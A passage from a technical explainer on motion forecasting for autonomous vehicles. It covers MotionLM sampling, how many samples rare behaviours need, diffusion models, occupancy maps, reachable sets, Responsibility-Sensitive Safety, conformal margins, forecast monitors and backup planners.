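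### Motion as a sequence of tokens

A forecaster can also learn a probability distribution over futures and sample from it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists several kinds of model that do this, including diffusion models and generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates trajectories and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

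*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, borrows the method of language models, which generate text one small piece, or token, at a time. Here each token stands for a short movement. The vocabulary has 169 tokens, one for each combination of 13 options in each of two directions. Most describe a change from the previous movement, so one token can mean "continue as before".

For an 8-second forecast of two cars, the software works like this:

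1. The network calculates the probability of each token for each car.
2. The software draws one token for each car at random, according to those probabilities.
3. Both cars move accordingly, and half a second of the forecast has passed.
4. The network takes both movements into account and calculates new probabilities.
5. After 16 rounds, the software has one joint future.

The model generates a future for a single car by choosing one of 169 tokens in each of 16 rounds, and it repeats this as often as needed. More than 10³⁵ sequences are possible, so the output format places no practical limit on the number of futures. Training makes the recorded tokens as probable as possible. The model has no separate components that could go untrained, duplicate each other or compete for a recording.

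Linking the cars at each step also makes their joint futures more consistent. Two predicted vehicles overlapped in 2.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when the software predicted each car without considering the other's new movements.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

Samples contain a behaviour only by chance. If the behaviour has a probability of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all leave it out is $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with a probability of 95%, the software therefore needs:

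$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a behaviour with a probability of 1%, this requires 299 samples. A probability of 10% requires 29, and 0.1% requires 2,995. If two agents each independently do something that has a 1% probability, seeing both in the same joint future requires 29,956 samples.

These figures assume that the forecaster assigns the right probability to the behaviour. If it assigns 0.1% to a behaviour whose true probability is 1%, 299 samples have only a 26% chance of including it.

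MotionLM also samples, at each step, only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Seff and colleagues found that this improved sample quality while keeping the samples varied. But no number of samples will produce a manoeuvre that has to begin with an excluded token.

The next table combines MotionLM's published results for one network with the chance of seeing a behaviour that has a 1% probability, ignoring the excluded tokens. Seff and colleagues measured the miss rates on Waymo's joint task after reducing the samples to six joint futures. They reported times for two agents on a recent graphics processor, but did not publish one for 512 samples.

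| Samples | Time | Chance of including a 1% behaviour | Miss rate with six joint futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 ms | 15% | 55.6% |
| 32 | 28 ms | 28% | 52.7% |
| 64 | 44 ms | 47% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 76 ms | 72% | 50.2% |
| 256 | 138 ms | 92% | 49.7% |
| 512 | – | 99% | 49.4% |

At the same rate of increase, 299 samples would take about 160 milliseconds. Between 64 and 512 samples, the chance of including the rare behaviour more than doubles, but the miss rate falls by less than 2 percentage points. Few test cases involve rare behaviours, and even when the samples include one, it may not be among the six joint futures that remain.

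Suppose that 299 samples contain 180 straight paths, 116 right turns and 3 left turns. A planner can't easily use 299 futures for each pair of agents, so MotionLM groups them with K-means, using non-maximum suppression to choose the starting centres. The left turn keeps a place only if it is far enough from the other paths and more common paths don't take all six places. The number of futures is therefore still limited, but by M instead of K.

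The count also gives an imprecise estimate of a behaviour's probability. A 1% behaviour should appear about three times in 299 samples, but it could easily appear once or five times. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the car should wait if the probability of stepping out is above 1%, and three occurrences in 299 samples are not enough to tell whether it is.

With fewer samples, the behaviour may appear in some forecasts but not others. At 64 samples, it would appear in about half of the forecasts, and a planner that started afresh each time might switch between slowing down and driving on. In 2019, Chai and colleagues objected to sampling because its results are not repeatable. Using the same random numbers for each forecast would reduce the switching, but a behaviour absent from one forecast could then stay absent from later ones.

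### More samples or more networks

MotionLM had lower miss rates than several forecasters that predict a fixed number of futures. When it predicted each agent separately, its miss rate on Waymo's test set was 10.6%, compared with 12.3% for Wayformer and 13.5% for MTR. When it predicted agents jointly, its miss rate was 41%, compared with 44% for MTR and 49% for Scene Transformer.

Much of that advantage came from combining up to eight separately trained networks. On the joint validation scenes, one network with 512 samples missed 49.4% of cases, while eight networks with 64 samples each, also 512 in total, missed 41.0%. Drawing more samples from one network can reveal only the futures to which that network gives some probability, and a second network, trained from a different starting point, may have learned others. Running eight networks takes more computation than running one, and Seff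 and colleagues suggest training a smaller, faster model to imitate the large one for use where time is short.

The parallel forecaster from Zhou and colleagues, which directly outputs a fixed list of six joint futures, has since beaten this result with a miss rate of 37.8% on Waymo's joint task. A forecaster evidently doesn't need sampling to score well. The comparison doesn't show that a fixed list is inherently better, because the two systems are years apart and differ in many ways.

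### Diffusion and flow models

*MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, turns random noise into a joint future in 32 steps. Training adds noise to a recorded future and teaches the network to recover the original. The penalty is the squared distance between the network's output and the original, the same kind of penalty that leads a forecaster with one output to predict a path midway between two manoeuvres.

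It works here because the noisy input gradually shows which future to aim for. Suppose again that cars end either 0 or 10 metres to the right with equal probability, and that the noisy position is 7 metres.

- If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 metres, the position says almost nothing about the original. The best guess is 5.02 metres, close to the average.
- If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, an original of 10 metres is about 150 times as likely as 0. The best guess is 9.93 metres.

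The first steps therefore move the sample towards the average, and later steps move it towards one manoeuvre. A different random start can lead to the other manoeuvre. Each sample covers all agents together, so the method can represent linked choices, such as one car going while another waits.

Jiang and colleagues can also calculate the probability density of each sample, which helps to rank the samples. As with the components of a mixture, this density describes one exact path, so a manoeuvre with many variants may have a low density for each.

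Their method can also steer the samples. At each step, the software adjusts the trajectories to reduce a penalty that the user defines, for example to avoid collisions or to make an agent pass through a given point. The team proposes using this to enforce rules and create test scenarios. A planner might use it to look for futures in which a pedestrian enters the car's path, instead of waiting for one among 299 random samples. But steered samples no longer occur in proportion to their probability, so the software would have to estimate separately how likely such a future is.

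The main drawback is the amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues say that diffusion models cover possible behaviour better, but consider their many steps a poor fit for real-time use in a car. Flow models need fewer steps because they learn a more direct route from noise to trajectory. MoFlow, from 2025, needs only one step. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its errors on ETH-UCY were 0.21 and 0.34 metres, the same as those of MGF, which uses fixed clusters.

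*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) examines how results scale with the amount of computation used at inference, as well as with model and dataset size.

Sampling models remove K from the network and avoid components that get too little training signal. They can still collapse, as the planner in *PRISM* did when it produced near-identical samples. The samples still have to be pruned, and a behaviour absent from the training data will have a very low probability, so finding it takes many samples.

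### Occupancy maps

A forecaster can predict an occupancy map instead of a list of futures. The software divides the area around the car into small squares, called cells, and predicts the probability that each will be occupied at each future moment. If an oncoming car may go straight, turn left or turn right, the map shows some probability along all three routes. It can represent a fourth route without an extra component.

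The size of the map doesn't depend on the number of agents or futures. An area of 80 by 80 metres with half-metre cells has 25,600 cells, so a forecast for 16 future moments contains 409,600 numbers. Six trajectories of 16 positions each, with their probabilities, need 198 numbers per agent, or 5,940 for 30 agents. Larger cells would reduce the number of values in the map but make it less precise. Zhou and colleagues mention rounding errors and heavy computation as drawbacks of forecasters that represent the scene as an image.

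A single map for all agents doesn't show which agent will be where. In the earlier example, two cars arrive at a gap wide enough for one, and exactly one will go. The map correctly shows the gap as occupied with a probability of 100%, which is all the ego vehicle needs if it plans to use the gap itself. But the map gives each car's waiting place a probability of 50% and doesn't show that if one car goes, the other will wait. A contingency planner needs this dependence to prepare a separate response to each future.

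The map also doesn't record how occupancy at one moment relates to occupancy at the next. Suppose a planned path crosses two places, each with a 5% chance of being occupied when the ego vehicle gets there. The risk of a collision is 5% if the same pedestrian would block both places in the same future, and 10% if the places are blocked in two futures that cannot both happen, but the map is identical in both cases.

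Rare behaviour can still disappear. If a left turn has a probability of 1%, and the turning car is equally likely to be in any of 40 places that don't overlap, each place has a probability of only 0.025%. Software that ignores cells below 0.1% would miss the whole turn. Over-segmentation causes a similar problem, but with small probabilities for components instead of cells. A planner that adds up the small values along its path can avoid the problem, but it also adds up any errors in them.

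Some forecasters convert a predicted occupancy map into trajectories. Jiang and colleagues describe two of them, HOME and GOHOME, which derive trajectories from samples of the map. This restores a path for the planner to follow over time, but someone again has to decide how many trajectories to keep.

An occupancy map passed directly to the planner removes two causes of an unmodelled future, a small K and the pruning of trajectories. It has no components that could collapse onto one behaviour, but it still learns from the same recordings, so a route that no recorded driver took will probably appear empty. Comparing the map with a fixed list of trajectories is difficult because minADE, minFDE and miss rate all require trajectories, which the map does not provide.

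## Safeguards that do not rely on a list of futures

A self-driving car can also allow for movements missing from its list of predictions. It can stay out of every place another road user could reach, keep enough distance to stop, add a safety margin based on past prediction errors, or brake when a road user leaves its predicted paths. These safeguards make the ride slower or less comfortable, and they still depend on assumptions about what other people will do.

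### Reachable sets

An agent's reachable set at a given moment contains every position it could occupy by then, given its current motion and the limits on how it can move. Computing the set doesn't require choosing K, because it covers all the paths the agent could take rather than the few a forecaster would pick.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, start with a physical limit. They assume that a car cannot accelerate, brake or swerve at more than 8 m/s². If the car is at $p_0$ with velocity $v_0$, and $a$ is this limit, its position after $t$ seconds must lie in a disc:

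$$\lVert p - (p_0 + v_0 t) \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

The centre of the disc is the point the car would reach at constant velocity. The software enlarges the disc to allow for the car's size and measurement errors.

It then removes whatever the traffic rules forbid. The standard settings assume that drivers stay on the road, do not reverse, keep out of oncoming lanes, give way where they should and exceed the speed limit by at most 20%. The next table applies some of these rules to a car travelling at 10 m/s along a straight lane with a limit of 50 km/h. The table ignores the car's size and engine power.

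| Time ahead | Physical limit only | Within the lane, with speed limit and no reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 to 14 m ahead, up to 4 m to either side | 6 to 14 m ahead |
| 2 s | 4 to 36 m ahead, up to 16 m to either side | 6 to 31 m ahead |
| 3 s | From 6 m behind to 66 m ahead, up to 36 m to either side | 6 to 47 m ahead |

The radius grows with the square of time, and after 3 seconds the disc for a single car is 72 metres across. With a few cars at a junction, the discs leave no free road and the ego vehicle cannot move. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes worst-case sets as safe but often too conservative to plan with.

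Traffic rules shrink the sets enough for the car to drive, but they also exclude illegal moves that drivers sometimes make. In one of Koschi and Althoff's road tests, the software had no information about who had right of way, so the set for an oncoming car extended across the ego vehicle's lane and the planner found no safe path. A priority rule would have kept the set out of that lane, but it would also have excluded the dangerous case in which the oncoming driver turns instead of waiting.

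If an agent breaks a rule, the software relaxes that rule for that agent. In CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool based on this method, the set then grows and leaves the ego vehicle less room. The speeding driver in the Cruise crash of June 2022 was 60% over the limit, so Koschi and Althoff's software would have raised its allowance for that driver from 20% to 70%. This correction comes too late when a driver obeys every rule until making an illegal turn.

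The team tested the method on four 17-kilometre drives near Munich, with a horizon of 3 seconds and 29,818 planning steps. They calculated the ego vehicle's paths after the drives, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving on those roads. The planner failed to find a new safe path in "only a few situations", but the paper gives no count. The software had to raise its acceleration limit in 6.9% of cases for pedestrians and in 0.03% for motor vehicles. Most rule violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map.

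Computing the sets took about 10 milliseconds per planning step for a 2-second horizon. It takes longer when the vehicle's response to steering and braking is also uncertain. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026), computing the full set for one small simulated vehicle took 457 milliseconds. Computing only how far it could move in one direction, such as towards the ego vehicle, took 154 milliseconds, so this shortcut saves time for up to two directions. In the reported directions, its result fell short of the full set's edge by up to 4.8%, so the set is no longer guaranteed to include everywhere the vehicle could go.

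### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the forecast with rules about distance and who must give way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye designed the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) so that a car never causes an accident, though it could still be in one. For example, a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if a neighbouring car drives into it.

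The best-known rule sets the gap to the vehicle in front. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
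- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rear car will then apply at the least.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while it stops. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 seconds, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s²:

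$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ metres}$$

With a gap of 40 metres, the rear car can stop in time whenever the front car brakes, so it does not need to predict whether or when that will happen.

The required gap depends heavily on the settings. If the rear car must also brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to about 13 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to discussions with regulators, so the rule alone does not determine how cautious a car should be.

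The settings also define which behaviour counts as reasonable, and the rule does not protect against anything beyond them. Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, decelerating far faster than 8 m/s². The rear car would need a gap of about 65 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap were 40 metres and the rear car braked at 4 m/s², it would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s.

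The rule for cars approaching head-on has a similar gap. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal check of RSS, both cars share responsibility for avoiding the collision. The safe distance therefore assumes that the oncoming driver will brake too, which a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road may not do.

RSS can therefore cover a future the forecaster omitted, if that future is reasonable under the rules. For an unreasonable future, RSS mainly determines who was at fault.

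### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the margin around its predictions. According to *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), it works with any fixed model and needs only a measure of error and calibration examples, which the model should not have seen in training.

With 1,000 calibration scenes and a target of 95%, the procedure is:

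1. Measure the forecast error in each scene.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95 and round up to 951.
4. Use the 951st smallest error as the margin around every forecast.

If the next scene comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration scenes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 951st-smallest calibration error is therefore at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%.

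This guarantee holds even for a poor forecaster, but the margin may then be very large. Suppose the error is the distance from the agent's real endpoint to the nearest listed trajectory. In this invented example, the error is at most 2 metres in 930 scenes. In the other 70, the car turned left but no listed trajectory did, and the errors are spread evenly from 12 to 26 metres. The margin is the 951st smallest error, which is the 21st smallest of these 70, or about 16 metres.

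The planner now keeps 16 metres away from every predicted endpoint, even for a car on a straight road with nowhere to turn. Whenever more than 5% of the calibration scenes are misses, the margin must exceed the miss threshold, so the omitted futures make the planner more cautious in every scene. QCNet's miss rate on Waymo is well above 5%, even with six trajectories.

With only 30 misses, the 951st smallest error would be below 2 metres. The margin would look reasonable but would not protect the planner from the left turn, because all 30 turns fall within the 5% that the guarantee leaves out. A single margin therefore handles an omitted behaviour badly whether it is common or rare.

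Some methods vary the margin from scene to scene. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) does this with conformalised quantile regression, which widens the interval where the model predicts larger errors. That should help at junctions where the predicted error is large, but it helps less if the network predicts with high confidence that every car will go straight.

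A plan also has to stay safe at every time step. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. If a plan has ten checks at 95% each, the guarantee for the whole plan is only 50%. To guarantee 95% overall, each check needs 99.5%, and its margin becomes the 996th smallest of the 1,000 calibration errors. With 50 checks, the margin becomes the largest calibration error. Designers can avoid this by ranking scenes by their largest error over all time steps and taking a single margin from that ranking.

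### Calibration at a new intersection

The 95% figure assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. A new intersection may break this assumption. Suppose 3% of cars turned left in the calibration data and the forecaster missed all of them, but the margin stayed at 2 metres. If 20% of cars turn left at the new intersection and the forecaster misses them too, the true coverage there is at most 80%.

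Coverage can also be poor at a familiar intersection, because the guarantee applies only to the average across all scenes. If 90% of scenes are straight roads with 99% coverage, and the rest are intersections with 59%, the average is still 95%. Calibrating separately for intersections would correct this, but each kind of intersection then needs enough recordings of its own.

Using the forecasts can also change the traffic. If the ego vehicle drives more cautiously than the car that recorded the calibration data, other drivers may take gaps they would not otherwise have taken.

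### Monitors that compare forecasts with events

A run-time monitor checks the forecasts while the car is driving. The simplest kind raises an alarm when an agent is farther than a set distance from every listed trajectory.

An alarm that triggers when a car strays a set distance from its predicted path will trigger later if that distance is larger. If an oncoming car begins a left turn that was not among the predicted futures, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², it takes 1 second to move 1 metre from its predicted path. An ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 metres in that time and then needs another 13 metres to stop. With a threshold of 25 centimetres, the alarm would trigger after half a second, but ordinary drifting within a lane would also trigger it.

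A new forecast may reflect the turn as quickly as a monitor would detect it, so a monitor is most useful when the forecaster keeps repeating a mistake, as Waymo's may have done with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) present a monitor for more gradual failures, such as those caused by snow or a faulty sensor. They point out that forecasts can become much less accurate without any rise in the network's uncertainty estimates. Errors also switch between low and high levels in normal traffic, so a single large error is not good evidence of a fault.

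The monitor groups errors into blocks of 50 and compares pairs of consecutive errors in each block with those in the training data. These pairs show how often the forecaster switches between low and high error. When a block differs by more than a small allowance, the monitor adds the excess to a running total, and it sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

They tested it on recorded trajectories after shifting the positions by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecast error. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that the monitor rates a shifted case as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the results for the earlier monitor from *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025).

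| Traffic | Ranking score | False alarms when detecting 95% of shifts | Same, earlier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.93 | 24% | 36% |
| Mixed urban | 0.89 | 31% | 43% |
| Dense urban | 0.84 | 39% | 51% |

The new monitor is clearly better, but it still raises too many false alarms to be used to trigger emergency braking. If one case in a hundred is a real shift, the settings for mixed urban traffic would produce about 32 false alarms for each correct one.

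The average detection delay was 17.5 time steps, compared with 26.9 for the earlier monitor. At ten steps per second, this would be 1.75 seconds, and a car at 10 m/s would travel further than its stopping distance in that time. The 17.5-step delay is also puzzling because the monitor makes a decision only once every 50 errors. The paper gives the corresponding false-alarm setting as "about 2" without a clear unit, so the delays are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how a car would perform.

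This approach has an unavoidable delay, because the full error of a 3-second forecast cannot be known until the 3 seconds have passed.

Other monitors check the ego vehicle's plan before it is carried out. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the safety monitors used for comparison each flagged between zero and four of nine unsafe plans. Nine cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but the result gives little reason to rely on such monitors alone.

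### Backup planners

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response ready. Many backup planners prepare one in advance:

1. The main planner proposes the next short stretch of driving.
2. The software adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the car from there to a stop.
3. It checks the braking manoeuvre against the reachable sets of the other road users.
4. If the manoeuvre is safe, the car drives the next stretch. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

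The car can therefore always stop safely, provided that the sets contain everything the other road users do. Koschi and Althoff demonstrated this in a car park with a BMW travelling at 2 m/s. The planned path did not account for pedestrians, but the car stopped when one blocked the way and continued after the person left.

This design also limits how far the reachable sets grow, because the check ends when the car has stopped. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that a comfortable stop takes longer, so the sets are larger and block more plans. From 10 m/s, a car stops in 2 seconds at 5 m/s² but needs 5 seconds at 2 m/s². Without traffic rules, the disc for another car has a radius of 16 metres after 2 seconds and 100 metres after 5 seconds. Designers who want the car to make progress therefore have a reason to choose a harsh emergency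 stop.

Reachable sets can also cover road users the car hasn't seen. A forecaster has no track to extend for them, but the software can assume a hidden vehicle at every edge of its view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a February 2024 crash in which a Waymo car hit a cyclist who had been hidden by a delivery truck.

They simulated a car approaching the top of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², it needs 25.5 metres to stop. Three planners handled this differently:

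- A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest.
- The same planner with a separate safety check braked hard at the last moment, whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, it then accelerated sharply until the check intervened again.
- A planner that took the safety check into account slowed down early and never needed emergency braking.

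This is one simple scenario in a single lane, so it gives no collision rates, but it shows that adding a backup to an unchanged planner can produce needless hard braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs and identifies a related weakness. All three judge the main plan by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work. If the backup can only brake, the filter may reject a plan to steer safely around an obstacle.

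A backup also needs to be independent of the forecast it protects against. Cruise's reflexive planner was not independent, because it braked in response to the same wrong prediction. Reachable sets are more independent, but they rely on the same traffic rules in the map as the forecast. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachable sets to check a language model's driving decisions, guarantees safety only if other road users follow the assumed rules.

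Other steps can follow a stop. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four responses in order: stop, back up to the last safe position, search for a new plan, and call a human operator. It also recommends reporting both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses these responses, because a robot can avoid collisions by constantly stopping.

### Collisions and lost speed

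In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off. They used a scene from recorded motorway traffic in which a driver starts to change lanes, pauses, then suddenly continues into the ego vehicle's path. They varied the initial gap in 11 steps and ran each version three times.

Their own planner learns a reachable set for each driver. The set starts small, based on accelerations of up to 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² sideways, and the planner enlarges it whenever the driver exceeds these values. The car follows an efficient path but keeps a second path ready that avoids the whole set. In the table, sideways jerk is the highest rate at which sideways acceleration changed, a measure of how abruptly the car swerved.

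| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted path only | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Large fixed sets, with a second path | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, with a second path | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, with one path for everything | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |

The large fixed sets and the learned sets both eliminated collisions, but the fixed sets made the car 21% slower and the learned sets only 3% slower. The last planner was the slowest even though it also learned its sets, which suggests that the second path matters as much as the learning. That planner also used different optimisation software, so the comparison is not exact.

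In a test at an intersection without signals, another car abruptly turned across the ego vehicle's path. The planner that used only predictions collided. The planner with large fixed sets waited until the intersection was clear, and the planner with learned sets slowed down and passed with 55 centimetres to spare.

The zero collision counts are limited evidence of safety. Even if all 33 motorway runs were independent, a true collision rate of up to about 9% could still have produced no collisions. The driver's first move towards the next lane also gave the software a chance to enlarge the set before the dangerous move. A driver who swerved without warning would be a harder test. The "worst-case" sets allowed for accelerations of only 3 m/s², whereas Koschi and Althoff assume 8 m/s².

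### Hazards of excess caution

A common objection is that a very cautious car creates its own dangers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, adds that an emergency manoeuvre might itself provoke a collision when others do not follow the rules. The motorcycle that ran into a braking Zoox vehicle shows this can happen. Yang and colleagues' results also partly support the objection, because the planner with large fixed sets swerved more than twice as abruptly as the one with learned sets.

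Holding the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance may settle who is to blame, but it does not prevent the crash.

A car can slow down gradually when the danger is visible in advance, as with a crest, a parked lorry or a pedestrian at the kerb. In Nyberg and colleagues' hill scenario, slowing to about 11 m/s before the crest would have let the car stop within the 15 metres it could see. Driving 50 metres at 11 m/s instead of 15 takes just over a second longer, and slowing gradually gives a driver behind time to react. It is harder to allow for an oncoming driver who turns without warning, because the ego vehicle would have to slow down for every oncoming car, even though few of them turn.
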